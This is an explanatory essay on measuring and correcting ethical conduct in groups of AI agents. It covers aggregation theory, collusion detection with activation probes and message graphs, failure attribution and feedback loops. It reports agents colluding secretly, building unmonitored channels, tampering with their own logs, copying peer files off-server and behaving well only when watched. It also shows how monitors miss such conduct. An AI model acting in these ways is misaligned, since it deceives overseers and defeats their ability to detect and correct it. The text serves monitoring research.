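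The other measures also contain value judgements, but less visibly. The plain count sets w at 1. The grader gave a score of 1 for one lie and 9 for two breaches, in effect setting w at 4.5, and anyone who uses the mean adopts that weight. Averages also assume that equal differences between scores are equally important. *Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) points out that some criteria give only an order, without a meaningful scale of differences, and that a few extreme results can dominate a mean.

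If system B had told fewer lies and committed fewer breaches than system A, it would be better whatever positive weights the bank chose. When the ranking does depend on the weights, the bank can at least publish the weighting at which it changes, and readers can apply their own weights.

### What Arrow's theorem rules out

The bank could try to avoid weights by ranking the systems on each criterion and taking a majority vote among the criteria, but the vote may not produce a best system. Suppose three systems, P, Q and R, rank in that order on honesty, in the order Q, R, P on privacy, and in the order R, P, Q on fairness. P beats Q on two of the three criteria, Q beats R on two, and R beats P on two, so every system loses to another.

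Such circles also occur in practice. Gordienko and colleagues found them in 51 of the 57 subjects in a benchmark that records language models' accuracy and efficiency. Averaging each model's ranks avoids circles, but adding a model can then reverse the order of two others. This happened in 44 of the subjects. On world history, for example, Claude 3 Opus ranked ahead of GPT-3.5 until the researchers added Llama 2.

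The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that no method of combining rankings avoids every such problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) sets out the conditions, which no method can meet all at once when there are at least three systems and two criteria. The method must accept any combination of rankings and always return a consistent overall ranking. If every criterion ranks P above Q, the overall ranking must do so too. The overall order of P and Q must depend only on how the criteria rank those two. No single criterion may settle every comparison.

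Arrow's theorem doesn't apply to a choice between two systems, such as A and B in the table, and it doesn't rule out a good method for rankings that follow a pattern. The bank might be able to line up its systems from the most cautious to the boldest, so that each criterion favours one point on the line and ranks systems lower the further they are from it in either direction. With an odd number of criteria and no ties, majority voting then always gives a consistent order. Gordienko and colleagues tested 3,486 combinations of models and metrics, and 1,426 of them showed this pattern in all 57 subjects.

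The philosopher Susan Hurley argued that the theorem does not apply to moral criteria. People can change their preferences, so a voting method has to handle any combination of them. But there is only one way to rank two given acts by honesty, so a method for weighing moral criteria need not handle every conceivable ranking. Related theorems still pose some difficulties because they concern a single fixed set of rankings, though they rely on other assumptions that critics reject.

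The most useful way for a monitor to get around the theorem is to use more information than rankings contain. If every criterion grades systems on a shared scale, such as "good", "acceptable" and "terrible", the bank can compare their median grades, a method that meets versions of Arrow's conditions adapted to grades. Numerical scores also help, but only if the bank can compare them across criteria. The economist Amartya Sen proved that measuring the strength of each person's preferences is not enough to avoid Arrow's result unless those strengths can be compared between people. The bank would likewise have to say how much dishonesty is as bad as a given loss of privacy.

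According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, Sen also held that evaluating social outcomes may require more than rankings. Arrow's theorem therefore leaves open the possibility of measuring a group's ethics, but it does show that the bank can't avoid making a value judgement by refusing to use weights.

### Agents that fail on the same day

The measures in the table describe what a group has already done. To judge risk, the bank also needs to know how likely its agents are to fail together. Suppose it has N agents, and each has a probability p of breaking a rule on a given day. The expected number of violators that day is Np whether or not the agents tend to fail together, but the spread around Np depends on how correlated their violations are.

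To calculate the spread, count each agent as 1 on a day when it breaks a rule and 0 otherwise. The variance of one agent's count is p(1 − p). If every pair of agents has correlation r, the covariance of each pair is rp(1 − p). The variance of the total is the sum of the N variances and the N(N − 1) covariances, since each pair appears twice:

variance = Np(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)r].

For 100 agents and p = 0.01, the expected number of violators is 1 a day, whatever the correlation r. If the agents fail independently, r is 0 and the variance is 0.99. At least one agent then breaks the rule on 63% of days, but days with more than five violators are very rare. If r is 1, the variance is 99. No agent breaks the rule on 99% of days, and all 100 break it on the other 1%. Even a modest correlation has a large effect in a big group because there are so many pairs of agents. With r = 0.1, the variance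 is 10.8.

Copies of one model that receive similar information may well be closer to the correlated case. A bank that tested each agent separately would find a violation rate of 1% whatever the correlation. To estimate r, it would have to compare the agents' individual logs by date and see which failures coincided. A perfectly correlated group also has a 74% chance of getting through its first 30 days without a violation, so the bank might take a clean record as evidence that its agents are much safer than they are.

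Whether correlation makes a group worse depends on how harm accumulates. If each violation harms one customer and the harms add up, both groups do the same damage in the long run, and the correlated group harms nobody on most days. But harm often grows faster than the number of failures. When a few agents fail, others can take over their work and staff can phone the affected customers, but when all 100 fail, no agents are left to take over. If harm rises with the square of the number of violators, the expected harm per day is 1.99 units for independent agents and 100 units for perfectly correlated ones.

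The formula gives the variance but not the chance that all the agents fail together. When r lies between 0 and 1, that chance can differ between groups with the same p and r. A bank worried about such a failure has to examine what could cause it, such as a faulty update that reaches every agent at once.

### Two systems with the same summary

If two systems differ ethically but a chosen summary has the same value for both, a monitor that receives only that summary must give them the same verdict, which will be wrong for at least one of them. The independent and correlated groups are one example of this limit, and the bank with two fair lenders is another.

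The monitor can distinguish the two systems only if it receives information that differs between them. For the 100 agents, daily counts over several months would be enough, but the long-run average would not. Without such information, a more intelligent monitor would not help. Neither would one that raises the alarm at random, because it would do so with the same probability for both systems. If it flagged the bad system 90% of the time, it would also flag the good one 90% of the time.

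A total can also stay nearly constant while conduct changes. In the replication of the peer study, the researchers tested a small open model, OLMo-3-7B, after each of three stages of training. The rates of four kinds of misconduct added up to 16.3, 17.5 and 15.1 percentage points. Between the first stage and the last, the rate of copying a peer's files to another server fell from 9.1 to 2.8, while the rate of behaving well only under observation rose from 0.7 to 5.0. Somebody who saw only the totals would have missed both changes, and somebody who tracked only the copying of files would have thought that training had solved most of the problem. The researchers tested only one model this way, so the result may not be typical.

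The limit applies to a particular summary and a particular ethical difference, so a summary that fails for one purpose may be good enough for another.

### When the score becomes a target

The British economist Charles Goodhart observed in the 1970s that a statistical pattern tends to break down once a government uses it to control the economy. A later, more general version of Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. An ethics score becomes a target as soon as a developer trains agents to raise it or a feedback layer penalises agents that score badly.

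Part of the problem arises even when nobody tries to cheat. Suppose a developer writes 100 versions of an agent's instructions and keeps the one with the best ethics score. Each score reflects both the quality of the agent's conduct and the grader's errors, so the winning version probably benefited from a lucky error. If quality and error are independent, follow bell curves and vary by the same amount, we should expect only half of the winner's lead over the average version to be real. The amount due to error grows as the developer tries more versions.

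Pressure to score well can also break the link between the score and good conduct. At first, letters with cautious wording may come mostly from agents that treat applicants well, so the wording is a fair sign of good conduct. If the developer then trains agents on the grades, they can learn the wording without the conduct. Gordienko and colleagues cite a similar warning by Bowman and Dahl that when benchmarks concentrate on known failures, developers may build models that avoid those failures by making errors elsewhere, which creates "only the appearance of progress".

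Operators can also game the combined score. An operator whose bonus depends on the mean can add idle agents, and one whose bonus depends on the number of violations can have the agents refuse difficult applications. Both tactics improve the score without making the system more ethical.

The bank can slow the process by keeping some measures out of the feedback loop. It might train and penalise agents using rubric grades, but check every few months whether customers' complaints have fallen. If the grades improve and the complaints don't fall, the grades have probably stopped measuring what the bank cares about. This works only while nobody tries to reduce complaints for its own sake, for instance by making the complaints form harder to find.

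## Watching interactions, and tracing a harm back to agents

Suppose a customer has two accounts at the bank, numbered 0 and 1. One agent picks which account the customer's salary goes into, and another picks which account the rent comes out of. Both pick at random. If the picks differ, the rent payment bounces and the customer pays a penalty.

| Salary goes into | Rent comes out of | Result |
|---|---|---|
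| 0 | 0 | Rent paid |
| 0 | 1 | Penalty |
| 1 | 0 | Penalty |
| 1 | 1 | Rent paid |

An auditor who reads only the salary agent's log might learn, for example, that it picked account 1. The chance of a penalty is still 50%, as it was before. The same is true of reading only the rent agent's log. With both logs, the auditor knows for certain whether there was a penalty.

Information theorists measure information in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely. Each log alone contains 0 bits about the penalty, and the two together contain 1 bit. *Synergy* is information about an outcome that several sources carry only in combination. *Redundancy* is information that each source carries on its own, as when both agents write the penalty in their logs.

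Few real cases are as extreme as this one. If the salary agent picked account 1 nine times out of ten, a rent agent that picked account 0 would cause a penalty just as often, so the rent agent's log alone would be a useful warning.

A monitor can detect these penalties from component-level signals, but only if it keeps both agents' picks for each payment and matches them. If it summarises each agent's log first, it can lose the information it needs. For example, if each agent picks account 1 exactly 50 times over 100 payments, there could be as few as 0 penalties or as many as 100. Whether the monitor combines the picks before summarising matters more than whether it summarises at all. The two picks for one payment add up to 1 exactly when they differ, so that sum identifies every penalty with no false alarms, while the sum of a whole day's picks is nearly useless.

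The bank could also simply count the penalties. Joint signals are most useful when nobody records the harm, or when the bank wants to step in before it happens.

### Measuring coordination

In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Riedl (2025) looked for synergy in groups of ten agents playing a guessing game. Each agent guessed a whole number, and the guesses had to add up to a hidden target. The agents could not communicate and did not know the size of their group. After each round they learned only whether the total was too high or too low. If all ten react to "too high" by cutting their guesses sharply, the total becomes too low, and the group swings back and forth. To succeed, the agents have to react differently from one another.

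One of Riedl's tests asks whether the group as a whole predicts its own future better than its members do:

S = I(V now; V next) − [I(X₁ now; V next) + … + I(X₁₀ now; V next)].

V is the group's error, X₁ to X₁₀ are the individual guesses, and I is the information in bits that one quantity gives about another. A positive S indicates synergy. But if all ten guesses carry the same information, the formula subtracts it ten times, so S can be negative even when there is synergy. Another test compares the agents two at a time, which avoids this problem but misses synergy among larger sets. For instance, if three agents each picked 0 or 1 at random, and a harm occurred whenever an odd number of them picked 1, any two of their logs would give no information about whether the harm occurred.

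Riedl ran 200 groups of GPT-4.1 agents with each of three prompts. The first prompt only explained the game, the second also gave each agent a personality, and the third also told the agents to think about what the others might do. With every prompt, both tests found more synergy than in shuffled data. However, sets of three agents jointly gave significant information about the group's next error only with the third prompt. Neither synergy nor redundancy alone predicted success, but groups with both did better, which suggests that agents need to share an aim and complement one another.

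These tests would make a poor alarm. The evidence for synergy comes from pooling hundreds of groups. When Riedl applied the first test to each group separately, about 3.5% of the results were significant at the 5% level, less than the roughly 5% expected by chance. A team that divides its work sensibly will also show synergy, so finding it doesn't establish misconduct. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) recommends such measures for checking claims that a group is more than the sum of its parts, a use that suits them better.

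### Reading the agents' internal activity

Agents that collude may keep their coordination out of their messages. In *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, Rose, Cullen and colleagues (2026) therefore examined the agents' *activations*, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. They had four agents debate a question as a committee and vote for one of two options. In half of the 100 runs, two of them first agreed in a private channel to steer the vote towards the worse option and hide their plan. The researchers trained a probe, a simple classifier, to tell the colluders' activations from those of honest agents.

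The probe gives each of the four agents a suspicion score, and the monitor has to combine the scores. It could use the highest score, or subtract the average of the two lowest scores from the average of the two highest. If the scores are 5, 5, 1 and 1, the highest is 5 and the difference is 4. If a debate about fraud made all four agents score 5, the highest would still be 5, but the difference would be 0. The difference is therefore less likely to cause a false alarm when the topic raises every agent's score, but it would miss a plot that included all four agents. Another method doesn't use suspicion scores and instead measures how similar the agents' activations are to one another, so it keeps more of the joint information.

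Rose and colleagues then tested the probes on tasks outside their training. In a blackjack game, one agent counted cards and signalled the count to a partner through ordinary table talk. For each of the four open models tested, the best method separated colluding runs from honest ones almost perfectly. A Claude Sonnet model that was shown examples from the committee debates and then read the blackjack transcripts caught only 11 of the 20 colluding runs.

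Results were weaker on six other kinds of task, including sabotaged code reviews and stock manipulation. With a threshold that flagged 1% of honest runs, the best method for Llama 3.1 70B caught 38% of colluding runs. The tasks included only 36 honest runs, too few to measure a 1% rate with any precision.

The colluding agents in all these tests had been told to collude, but the researchers also tried the probes on an experiment in which agents had no such instruction. Two agents reviewed each other's work, but a software bug stopped them from sending enough text for a proper check. In 229 of 480 rounds, at least one agent colluded, which here meant accepting work it could not verify. Three of the five detection methods did no better than chance. The best ranked a random colluding round above a random honest one 73% of the time. The transcripts were even less helpful, since agents mentioned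 the coordination in only two of the 229 rounds. Rose and colleagues acknowledge that the agents may have shown poor judgement rather than colluded. The probes may also have learned to recognise agents following an instruction to collude, which would explain why they did so much worse without one.

No single way of combining the scores was best across models and tasks. The researchers expected this, because the best choice depends on how many agents collude and how strongly the collusion affects their activations. In a later study they cite, the probes still ranked runs well when agents had information about the monitoring, but a fixed threshold could miss many more colluders. A bank that rents its models over the internet normally could not use this method, because it would have no access to the activations.

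### Mapping the messages

Most operators can at least record the sender and recipient of each message. A monitor can turn these records into a graph, with a point for each agent and an arrow for each message, and look for unusual patterns. SentinelAgent, a 2025 system that Rose and colleagues mention, searches for anomalies in such a graph.

A network of messages can reveal indirect links that a count of messages between two agents would miss. The salary agent and the rent agent may never write to each other, but both may write to a scheduling agent that relays their messages. Rose and colleagues count such indirect contact as communication when they define collusion. They would also like to require that the agents would have behaved properly without the messages, but they drop this condition because a monitor cannot always rerun events to check it. Without that check, the network can show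 only who might have influenced whom.

The map also includes only the channels the monitor knows about. In Anthropic's market, sellers matched prices by reading a public board, so they needed no direct messages. In the attack on Hugging Face, according to Rose and colleagues, the agents built their own channels, which nobody was monitoring.

Checks on single agents can miss harmful work that has been split into harmless-looking parts. Chetan Arora of Monash University told The Indian Express that current monitoring is particularly likely to miss coordination that is visible only at the group level. He also said that roughly one in five agents in the Hugging Face attack had tried to tamper with their own activity records. A monitor that combines many agents' logs therefore needs copies that the agents cannot edit.

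### Half a million pairs

A group of n agents contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so 1,000 agents form 499,500 pairs. If a test wrongly flags 0.1% of innocent pairs, one pass over the group raises about 500 false alarms, and hourly passes raise about 12,000 a day. If only one pair is colluding, staff must find it among about 500 false alarms, even if the test never misses a colluding pair. Testing the agents three at a time would mean checking about 166 million combinations.

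The bank can reduce the number of false alarms by checking in stages. It could run a quick test on every pair, then a slower one on the 500 or so pairs that the quick test flags. If the slower test wrongly flags 1% of innocent pairs, and the two tests' errors are unrelated, about five false alarms remain for a person to examine. Each stage also misses some real cases. Two tests that each catch 90% of colluding pairs will together catch 81% if their misses are unrelated.

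In practice, the tests' errors may well be related. Any test that doesn't account for why agents act alike will flag two agents that serve the same customer as coordinated, so a second test may repeat the first one's mistake.

The bank could also check only the pairs that exchange messages. If each agent deals with ten others, there are 5,000 such pairs and about five false alarms per pass. But the bank would miss any pair that communicates through a hidden channel.

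Rose and colleagues describe a way to gather evidence over time but leave testing it to future work. Each pair starts with an evidence score of 1. After every interaction, the monitor multiplies the score by a number that is above 1 if the interaction looked suspicious and below 1 if it didn't. The monitor must choose these numbers to average no more than 1 for innocent pairs. Ville's inequality, a theorem from 1939, guarantees that an innocent pair has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of ever reaching a score of 1,000, however long the monitoring lasts.

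If the bank sets the alarm at a score of 1,000, it should expect at most about 500 false alarms over the whole life of the group, instead of 500 in every pass. At 10 million, it should expect at most 0.05. If each interaction between two colluding agents doubles their score, the score reaches 1,000 after 10 interactions and 10 million after 24. The bank can therefore eliminate nearly all the false alarms by waiting for 14 more interactions, but the agents may do damage in the meantime. These limits on false alarms hold only if the bank has a good model of how innocent pairs behave, which it has to estimate from its own records.

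### Finding the agent and the step

When an alarm is real, the bank needs to know which agents caused the harm and when. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked whether a language model could work this out from a log. They call a mistake decisive if correcting it, and letting the later steps follow from the correction, would have turned failure into success. If a log contains several decisive mistakes, they choose the earliest.

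This definition works best when one agent has clearly made a mistake. When the salary and rent agents choose different accounts, changing either choice would have prevented the penalty. If both choices count as mistakes, the rule selects whichever agent acted first, although neither choice was wrong by itself. The Cooperative AI Foundation wants to fund tools that can also trace a failure to an interaction or a chain of delegation, which would describe this case better.

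Zhang and colleagues collected 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems that had tried to answer practical questions, often by searching the web. Three experts spent 84 hours labelling the agent and step responsible for each failure, and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels before discussing them. The researchers then gave the logs to GPT-4o, which was best at naming the agent when it read the whole log at once and best at finding the step when it read one step at a time. On logs of up to ten steps, it found the right step less often than random guessing would have when it read the whole log at once.

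Later researchers have improved on these results. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on failures from the same collection. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) collected 220 new failures with fuller records that include the instructions and messages each agent received as well as what it wrote.

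| Test | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, whole log at once (Zhang and colleagues) | 53.5% | 8.7% |
| GPT-4o, one step at a time (Zhang and colleagues) | 32.1% | 14.2% |
| Claude Opus 5, automatically generated teams (Zheng and colleagues) | 66.7% | 50.8% |
| Claude Opus 5, hand-built team (Zheng and colleagues) | 82.1% | 35.7% |
| Full records (Chen and colleagues) | 65.9% | 30.3% |
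| Outputs only (Chen and colleagues) | 54% | 17% |

Newer models are clearly better at this task, but even Opus 5 missed the step in at least about half of the failures. The scores for the hand-built team rise in increments of 3.6 points, which implies a test set of only 28 logs, so small differences between models mean little.

Better records also help. Chen and colleagues estimate that in at least 21% of the original 184 failures, a developer could not reliably find the cause from the agents' outputs alone. Letting the investigating model rerun the system from a suspected step raised its accuracy in identifying the step responsible from 30.3% to 33.3%.

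Some models' activations seem to contain more information about the cause than their answers do. When Zheng and colleagues prompted Qwen 7B, a small open model, it found the right step in at most 14% of the automatically generated logs. A probe trained on the same model's activations found it in 48%. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) instead traces how an error passes from step to step, to separate its source from later steps that repeat it. The paper reports that this method finds the right step 3 to 4 percentage points more often than the previous best method.

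Errors in individual cases matter less when the bank looks for a pattern across many failures. In Zhang and colleagues' tests on the hand-built team, every method identified the agent that was most often responsible across the failures. The bank could use these methods to decide which agent to improve, but should be much more careful about relying on them in a single incident.

The experiments also concern wrong answers to questions with known solutions. After an ethical failure, investigators first have to decide what the right action would have been, and they may reasonably disagree. Even ordinary failures can be ambiguous, and *DeFA* (2026) notes that some cases in a newer collection have more than one acceptable answer. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) also grades the reasons a model gives for its choice.

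### Three agents where two are enough

Suppose the bank releases a customer's file if at least two of three agents approve the request, and all three approve a request they should have refused. If any one of them had refused, the other two approvals would still have been enough to release the file. Anyone looking for a single decisive mistake would therefore find no agent responsible.

The Shapley value, named after the economist Lloyd Shapley, divides an outcome among everyone who contributed to it. To calculate it, we consider every order in which the agents could approve and identify whose approval releases the file in each.

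| Order of approval | Agent whose approval releases the file |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | B |
| A, C, B | C |
| B, A, C | A |
| B, C, A | C |
| C, A, B | A |
| C, B, A | B |

Each agent releases the file in two of the six orders, so each has a share of 1/3. The general formula gives the same result without listing the orders:

share of agent i = sum over groups S without i of [s!(n − s − 1)!/n!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)].

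Here n is the number of agents, s is the size of group S, and v is 1 if a group's approvals release the file and 0 if they don't. Agent A makes a difference only when it joins B alone or C alone. Each case has a weight of 1/6, so A's share is 1/3. If A and B had approved and C had refused, A and B would each have a share of 1/2 and C would have 0.

The formula requires the bank to know what every possible group of agents would have caused. Three agents form eight groups, counting the empty one, but 20 form more than a million. In this example, the approval rule makes it obvious what each group would have caused. If the agents influenced one another, the bank would have to rerun events with some of them removed, and language models may behave differently each time. The bank could estimate the shares from a random sample of the orders in which agents can be added, but each order would still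 require several reruns.

### Cause and blame

A causal share measures how much difference an agent made, but blame also depends on what the agent knew, how careful it was and what it tried to do. Suppose the request for the customer's file was a forgery. Agent A recognised the forgery and approved the request anyway. Agent B carried out every check its job required and was fooled. Agent C skipped its checks. All three have a causal share of 1/3, but most people would blame A the most, C somewhat less, and B hardly at all. An agent that tried to leak the file but lacked access to it would have a causal share of zero, and it can still deserve blame.

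Methods of failure attribution use different rules for assigning responsibility, so they can attribute the same failure to different agents. Suppose one agent invents a fact, and a second agent, whose job is to catch such errors, lets it through. Zhang and colleagues' rule selects the agent that invented the fact, because that was the earliest mistake whose correction would have prevented the failure. Chen and colleagues' rule selects the checker, because the group could still have recovered until the checker missed the error. The Shapley value assigns each agent half of the responsibility, because the failure required both mistakes.

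The log is consistent with all three answers. A bank that wants to prevent the next failure might reasonably start with whichever agent is easier to fix. If it wants to penalise misconduct, it needs to establish what information each agent had and what its job was, and it may conclude that the person who gave the checker too little information to do its job is at fault.

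## Feedback loops that correct a group

Finding the agents behind a harm helps the bank only if it can then change what the group does. Like a thermostat, its feedback layer needs a sensor, a target and a return path. It also needs a suitable response to each fault, some idea of what each response will do, influence over the agents, and enough speed to act before the situation changes. Researchers in cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things, worked on these requirements decades before anyone built AI agents.

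### Enough responses for the faults

In 1956 the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby published the *law of requisite variety*, where "variety" means the number of distinct possibilities. A regulator is anything that tries to keep a system's results within bounds. Under this law, a regulator with too few responses can't control a system that goes wrong in many ways.

Suppose the bank's lending agents can go wrong in six ways, the feedback layer has two responses, and under either response each fault leads to a different result. The bank wants every result to fall within a set of n acceptable ones. Each response can bring at most n faults into that set, so two responses can deal with at most 2n faults. To cover all six, n must be at least 3. In general,

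number of different results ≥ number of faults / number of responses.

With two responses, the bank therefore can't secure one good result whatever happens. With six it might, if they are the right six.

Ten agents with four possible actions each can act in 4¹⁰ combinations, or about a million. The bank needs far fewer responses than that because most combinations call for the same one, but it has to know which differences between combinations call for a different response.

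The law also applies only if one response can't turn different faults into the same result. Halting all lending breaks this condition because it stops all six faults at once, though it also turns every customer away.

### What a regulator has to know

In 1970 Roger Conant and Ashby published the *good regulator theorem* in a paper titled "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system." Readers often take the title to mean that a controller needs an internal model of what it controls. This would be hard to achieve for a group of agents, because the feedback layer would have to predict how the group's many language models will react to one another.

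Conant and Ashby call a regulator good if it makes the system's results as predictable as possible. Their theorem proves only that, among the regulators that do this best, the simplest always gives the same response to the same state of the system. This fixed link from states to responses is all that "model" means in the proof. A thermostat that always switches the boiler on below 20 degrees has such a link, though it contains no information about boilers or insulation. The rule "if the approval gap exceeds five points, send doubtful cases to a person" has one too.

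"Good" also has a weak meaning in the theorem. A regulator that made a bank refuse everybody would count as good, because the bank's results would be perfectly predictable. The theorem gives no reason to think that a feedback layer must simulate the agents, but it also doesn't show that a simple rule will be enough. A bank that wants to try a response it has never used still needs some way to predict the effect.

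### Nine requirements for an ethical regulator

A regulator can be good at regulating without being morally good. *Ethical Regulators and Super-Ethical Systems* (Mick Ashby, 2020) starts from this ambiguity and proposes an *ethical regulator theorem*, which lists nine requisites that Ashby considers necessary and sufficient for a regulator to be both effective and ethical. The first six are enough for effectiveness.

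| Requisite | Meaning | Example for the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Goals in a clear order of priority | Limit bad loans first, then speed up decisions |
| Truth | Reliable information about past and present | Logs that the agents can't edit |
| Variety | Enough possible actions | Warn an agent, hold a loan, reroute applicants |
| Predictability | A model of what each action will do | An estimate of how rerouting would change the approval gap |
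| Intelligence | The ability to choose the best action | A program that chooses between rerouting and a halt |
| Influence | A path from the action to the system | Agents that receive new instructions and follow them |
| Ethics | Rules in a clear order of priority, with a veto over actions | "Approval rates may not differ by more than five points" |
| Integrity | Protection against tampering and failure | An alarm if somebody changes the rule |
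| Transparency | Proof afterwards that the regulator kept the rules | A secure audit trail |

He combines the first six in a formula, with each factor between 0 and 1:

effectiveness = purpose × truth × variety × predictability × intelligence × influence.

Mick Ashby multiplies the factors to express the idea that one weak factor can cripple the whole regulator. If every factor is 0.9, effectiveness is about 0.53. If influence then drops to 0.1, effectiveness falls to about 0.06. He doesn't believe that anyone can calculate meaningful values. He subtracts ethics from variety because ethical rules take options away. On this account, a politician who lies and cheats has an advantage over one who doesn't.

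One of his case studies is the Boeing 737 MAX, whose automatic system for correcting steep climbs relied on a single sensor. When that sensor failed on a Lion Air flight in October 2018, the system wrongly detected a steep climb and forced the nose down, and 189 people died. A second crash five months later killed 157. The correction would have been appropriate if the sensor reading had been accurate. A feedback layer that relied on one unreliable grader could do harm in the same way, by "correcting" agents that had done nothing wrong.

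Mick Ashby does not prove the result he calls a theorem. To show that each of the nine requisites is necessary, he asks the reader to consider whether a regulator could manage without it. To show that they are sufficient, he reports that no system he has considered needs anything else, and challenges others to find a counterexample. If somebody does, he will add a tenth requisite. This is a reasonable way to improve a checklist, and the requisites have some merit as one. For each requisite, evaluators ask how a system could fail, how it could improve and whether it is adequate, which makes 27 questions.

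A more serious objection is that the theorem equates ethics with obeying stated rules. Mick Ashby argues that people can know something seriously unethical has happened only because it broke a rule, written or unwritten. He leaves the quality of the rules to lawmakers, and accepts that a law-abiding machine might obey the laws of a regime such as Nazi Germany. Defining ethics this way gives engineers something definite to build. But a bank whose rules all concerned individual agents could pass his test if its two lenders were each fair, even with a 48-point gap between groups.

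### Corrections that arrive late

Speed isn't one of the nine requisites, although Mick Ashby mentions that some actions take effect much faster than others. It matters a great deal in a loop. Suppose the gap between the bank's approval rates for two groups is e points, and at each step the feedback layer removes a fraction k of the present gap:

e(next) = e(now) − k × e(now) = (1 − k) × e(now).

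The gap shrinks towards zero if 1 − k lies between −1 and 1, so k must lie between 0 and 2. When k is 0.5, the gap halves with each correction. When k is 1.5, each correction overshoots and the gap changes direction, but it still shrinks.

Now suppose the figures take one step to compile, so the feedback layer acts on the previous gap:

e(next) = e(now) − k × e(previous).

This loop settles only if k lies between 0 and 1. If the gap is multiplied by a fixed number z at every step, then z² − z + k = 0, and the two solutions multiply to give k. If k is 1 or more, at least one solution has a size of 1 or more, so the gap generally doesn't die away. If k lies between 0 and 1, both solutions are smaller than 1 in size, so the gap dies away.

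The table starts from a gap of 8 points. In the delayed loops, the previous gap was also 8.

| Step | k = 0.5, no delay | k = 1.5, no delay | k = 0.5, one step late | k = 1.5, one step late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 1 | 4 | −4 | 4 | −4 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | −16 |
| 3 | 1 | −1 | −2 | −10 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −2 | 14 |
| 5 | 0.25 | −0.25 | −1 | 29 |

A correction that works well with current figures can make things worse when the figures are old. In the last column, the feedback layer keeps correcting in the same direction after the gap has reversed. Longer delays require smaller corrections, so the upper limit on k falls to about 0.62 with a delay of two steps and about 0.15 with a delay of ten.

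In a group of agents, k depends on their combined reaction. Suppose the feedback layer tells ten lending agents that the bank has approved ten too few applicants from group Y. If each agent approves one more, k is 1 and the shortfall disappears. If each approves two more, k is 2, and the bank alternates between a surplus of ten and a shortfall of ten for as long as the loop runs. If each tries to make up the whole shortfall alone, k is 10, though an auditor who looked at only one agent might find its reaction sensible.

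Copies of one model are especially likely to over-correct together, as they can in Riedl's guessing game. To avoid this, the feedback layer could give each agent a share of the correction, or notify only one agent at a time.

Real agents don't respond in exact proportion to a message, so these limits are only a guide. Many measures of ethical error, such as the number of reckless loans, also can't fall below zero, so over-correction shows up in another way. An over-corrected group might refuse people who could easily repay, and a loop that counts only reckless loans would record this as a success.

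### Tracing the culprits and patching them

Alqithami (2025), in *Adaptive Accountability in Networked Multi-Agent Systems*, proposes a loop that traces responsibility among agents, detects harmful patterns and intervenes. He reports that in simulations with up to 100 agents, the interventions prevented harmful collusion or hoarding in over 90% of the configurations tested. A later, longer version, *Adaptive Accountability in Networked MAS* (2025), explains the method in detail and reports smaller effects.

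A tamper-evident log records the agents' observations, actions and rewards. A program then looks for events that help predict later ones, treats these predictive links as influence, and divides responsibility for a harmful event among the agents whose actions led to it. An action one link from the harm has a weight of 0.8, an action two links away has a weight of 0.64, and so on.

To detect harmful patterns, the program tracks a statistic for each norm. It uses the Gini index of the agents' rewards for inequality, the strongest statistical dependence between any two agents' actions for collusion, and the length of a queue for overload. Evidence builds up in a running total:

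S(new) = max(0, S(old) + Z − μ − δ).

Z is the current value of the statistic, μ is its normal value and δ is a tolerance. Suppose the Gini index is normally 0.20, the tolerance is 0.02, and the alarm sounds when the running total S reaches 0.30. If the index rises to 0.27, S grows by 0.05 per step and the alarm sounds after six steps. If the index rises only to 0.21, S stays at zero. Using a running total prevents brief fluctuations from causing false alarms, but it also delays the alarm when there is a real change.

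After an alarm, the agents most responsible for it lose some of their reward for 25 steps. Repeat offenders get a "policy patch", a small added network that blocks actions that break the norm. The program can also weaken the connections between suspected colluders. If several alarms occur close together, it freezes the agents' learning and calls a human operator.

Alqithami tested the loop on two games. In one, agents request shares of a limited resource, and taking close to the maximum breaks the norm. In the other, agents contribute to a common pot, and contributing too little breaks it. The loop reduced violations in 96% of the 324 combinations of game, group size and other settings, but the median reduction was only 11.9%, too small to say that the loop prevented violations.

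The table shows the share of violations in the resource game, with no adversarial agents.

| Version | 10 agents | 50 agents | 100 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 52.0% | 75.4% | 70.6% |
| Detection only | 52.0% | 75.4% | 70.6% |
| Penalties only | 52.0% | 75.4% | 70.8% |
| Patches only | 41.1% | 62.7% | 63.0% |
| Full loop | 41.1% | 62.6% | 63.4% |
| Hard limit on every agent | 0% | 0% | 0% |

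The patches did nearly all the work. This is awkward for the paper's main theorem, which concerns penalties. Alqithami proves that if the penalties outweigh what an adversary can gain, the long-run share of violations stays below

αH / (λH − g),

where α is the rate of false alarms, H is the number of steps a penalty lasts, λ is its size per step and g is the most an adversary can gain per step. In the experiment, penalties alone achieved nothing. The formula is also odd, because the limit falls as false alarms become rarer. Taken literally, a detector that never sounded an alarm would guarantee a group without violations. The proof avoids this absurdity only by assuming that violations don't tend to grow between interventions, and a group that needs a feedback loop may not meet that assumption.

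The simplest alternative, a hard limit on requests, did best. It eliminated violations by design, and the agents' total reward was slightly higher than with the full loop. The limit worked because anyone could recognise a violation from a single agent's request, a component-level signal. The detector can also use interaction signals, such as the dependence between two agents' actions, but the main test didn't measure the kind of harm for which the bank would need them.

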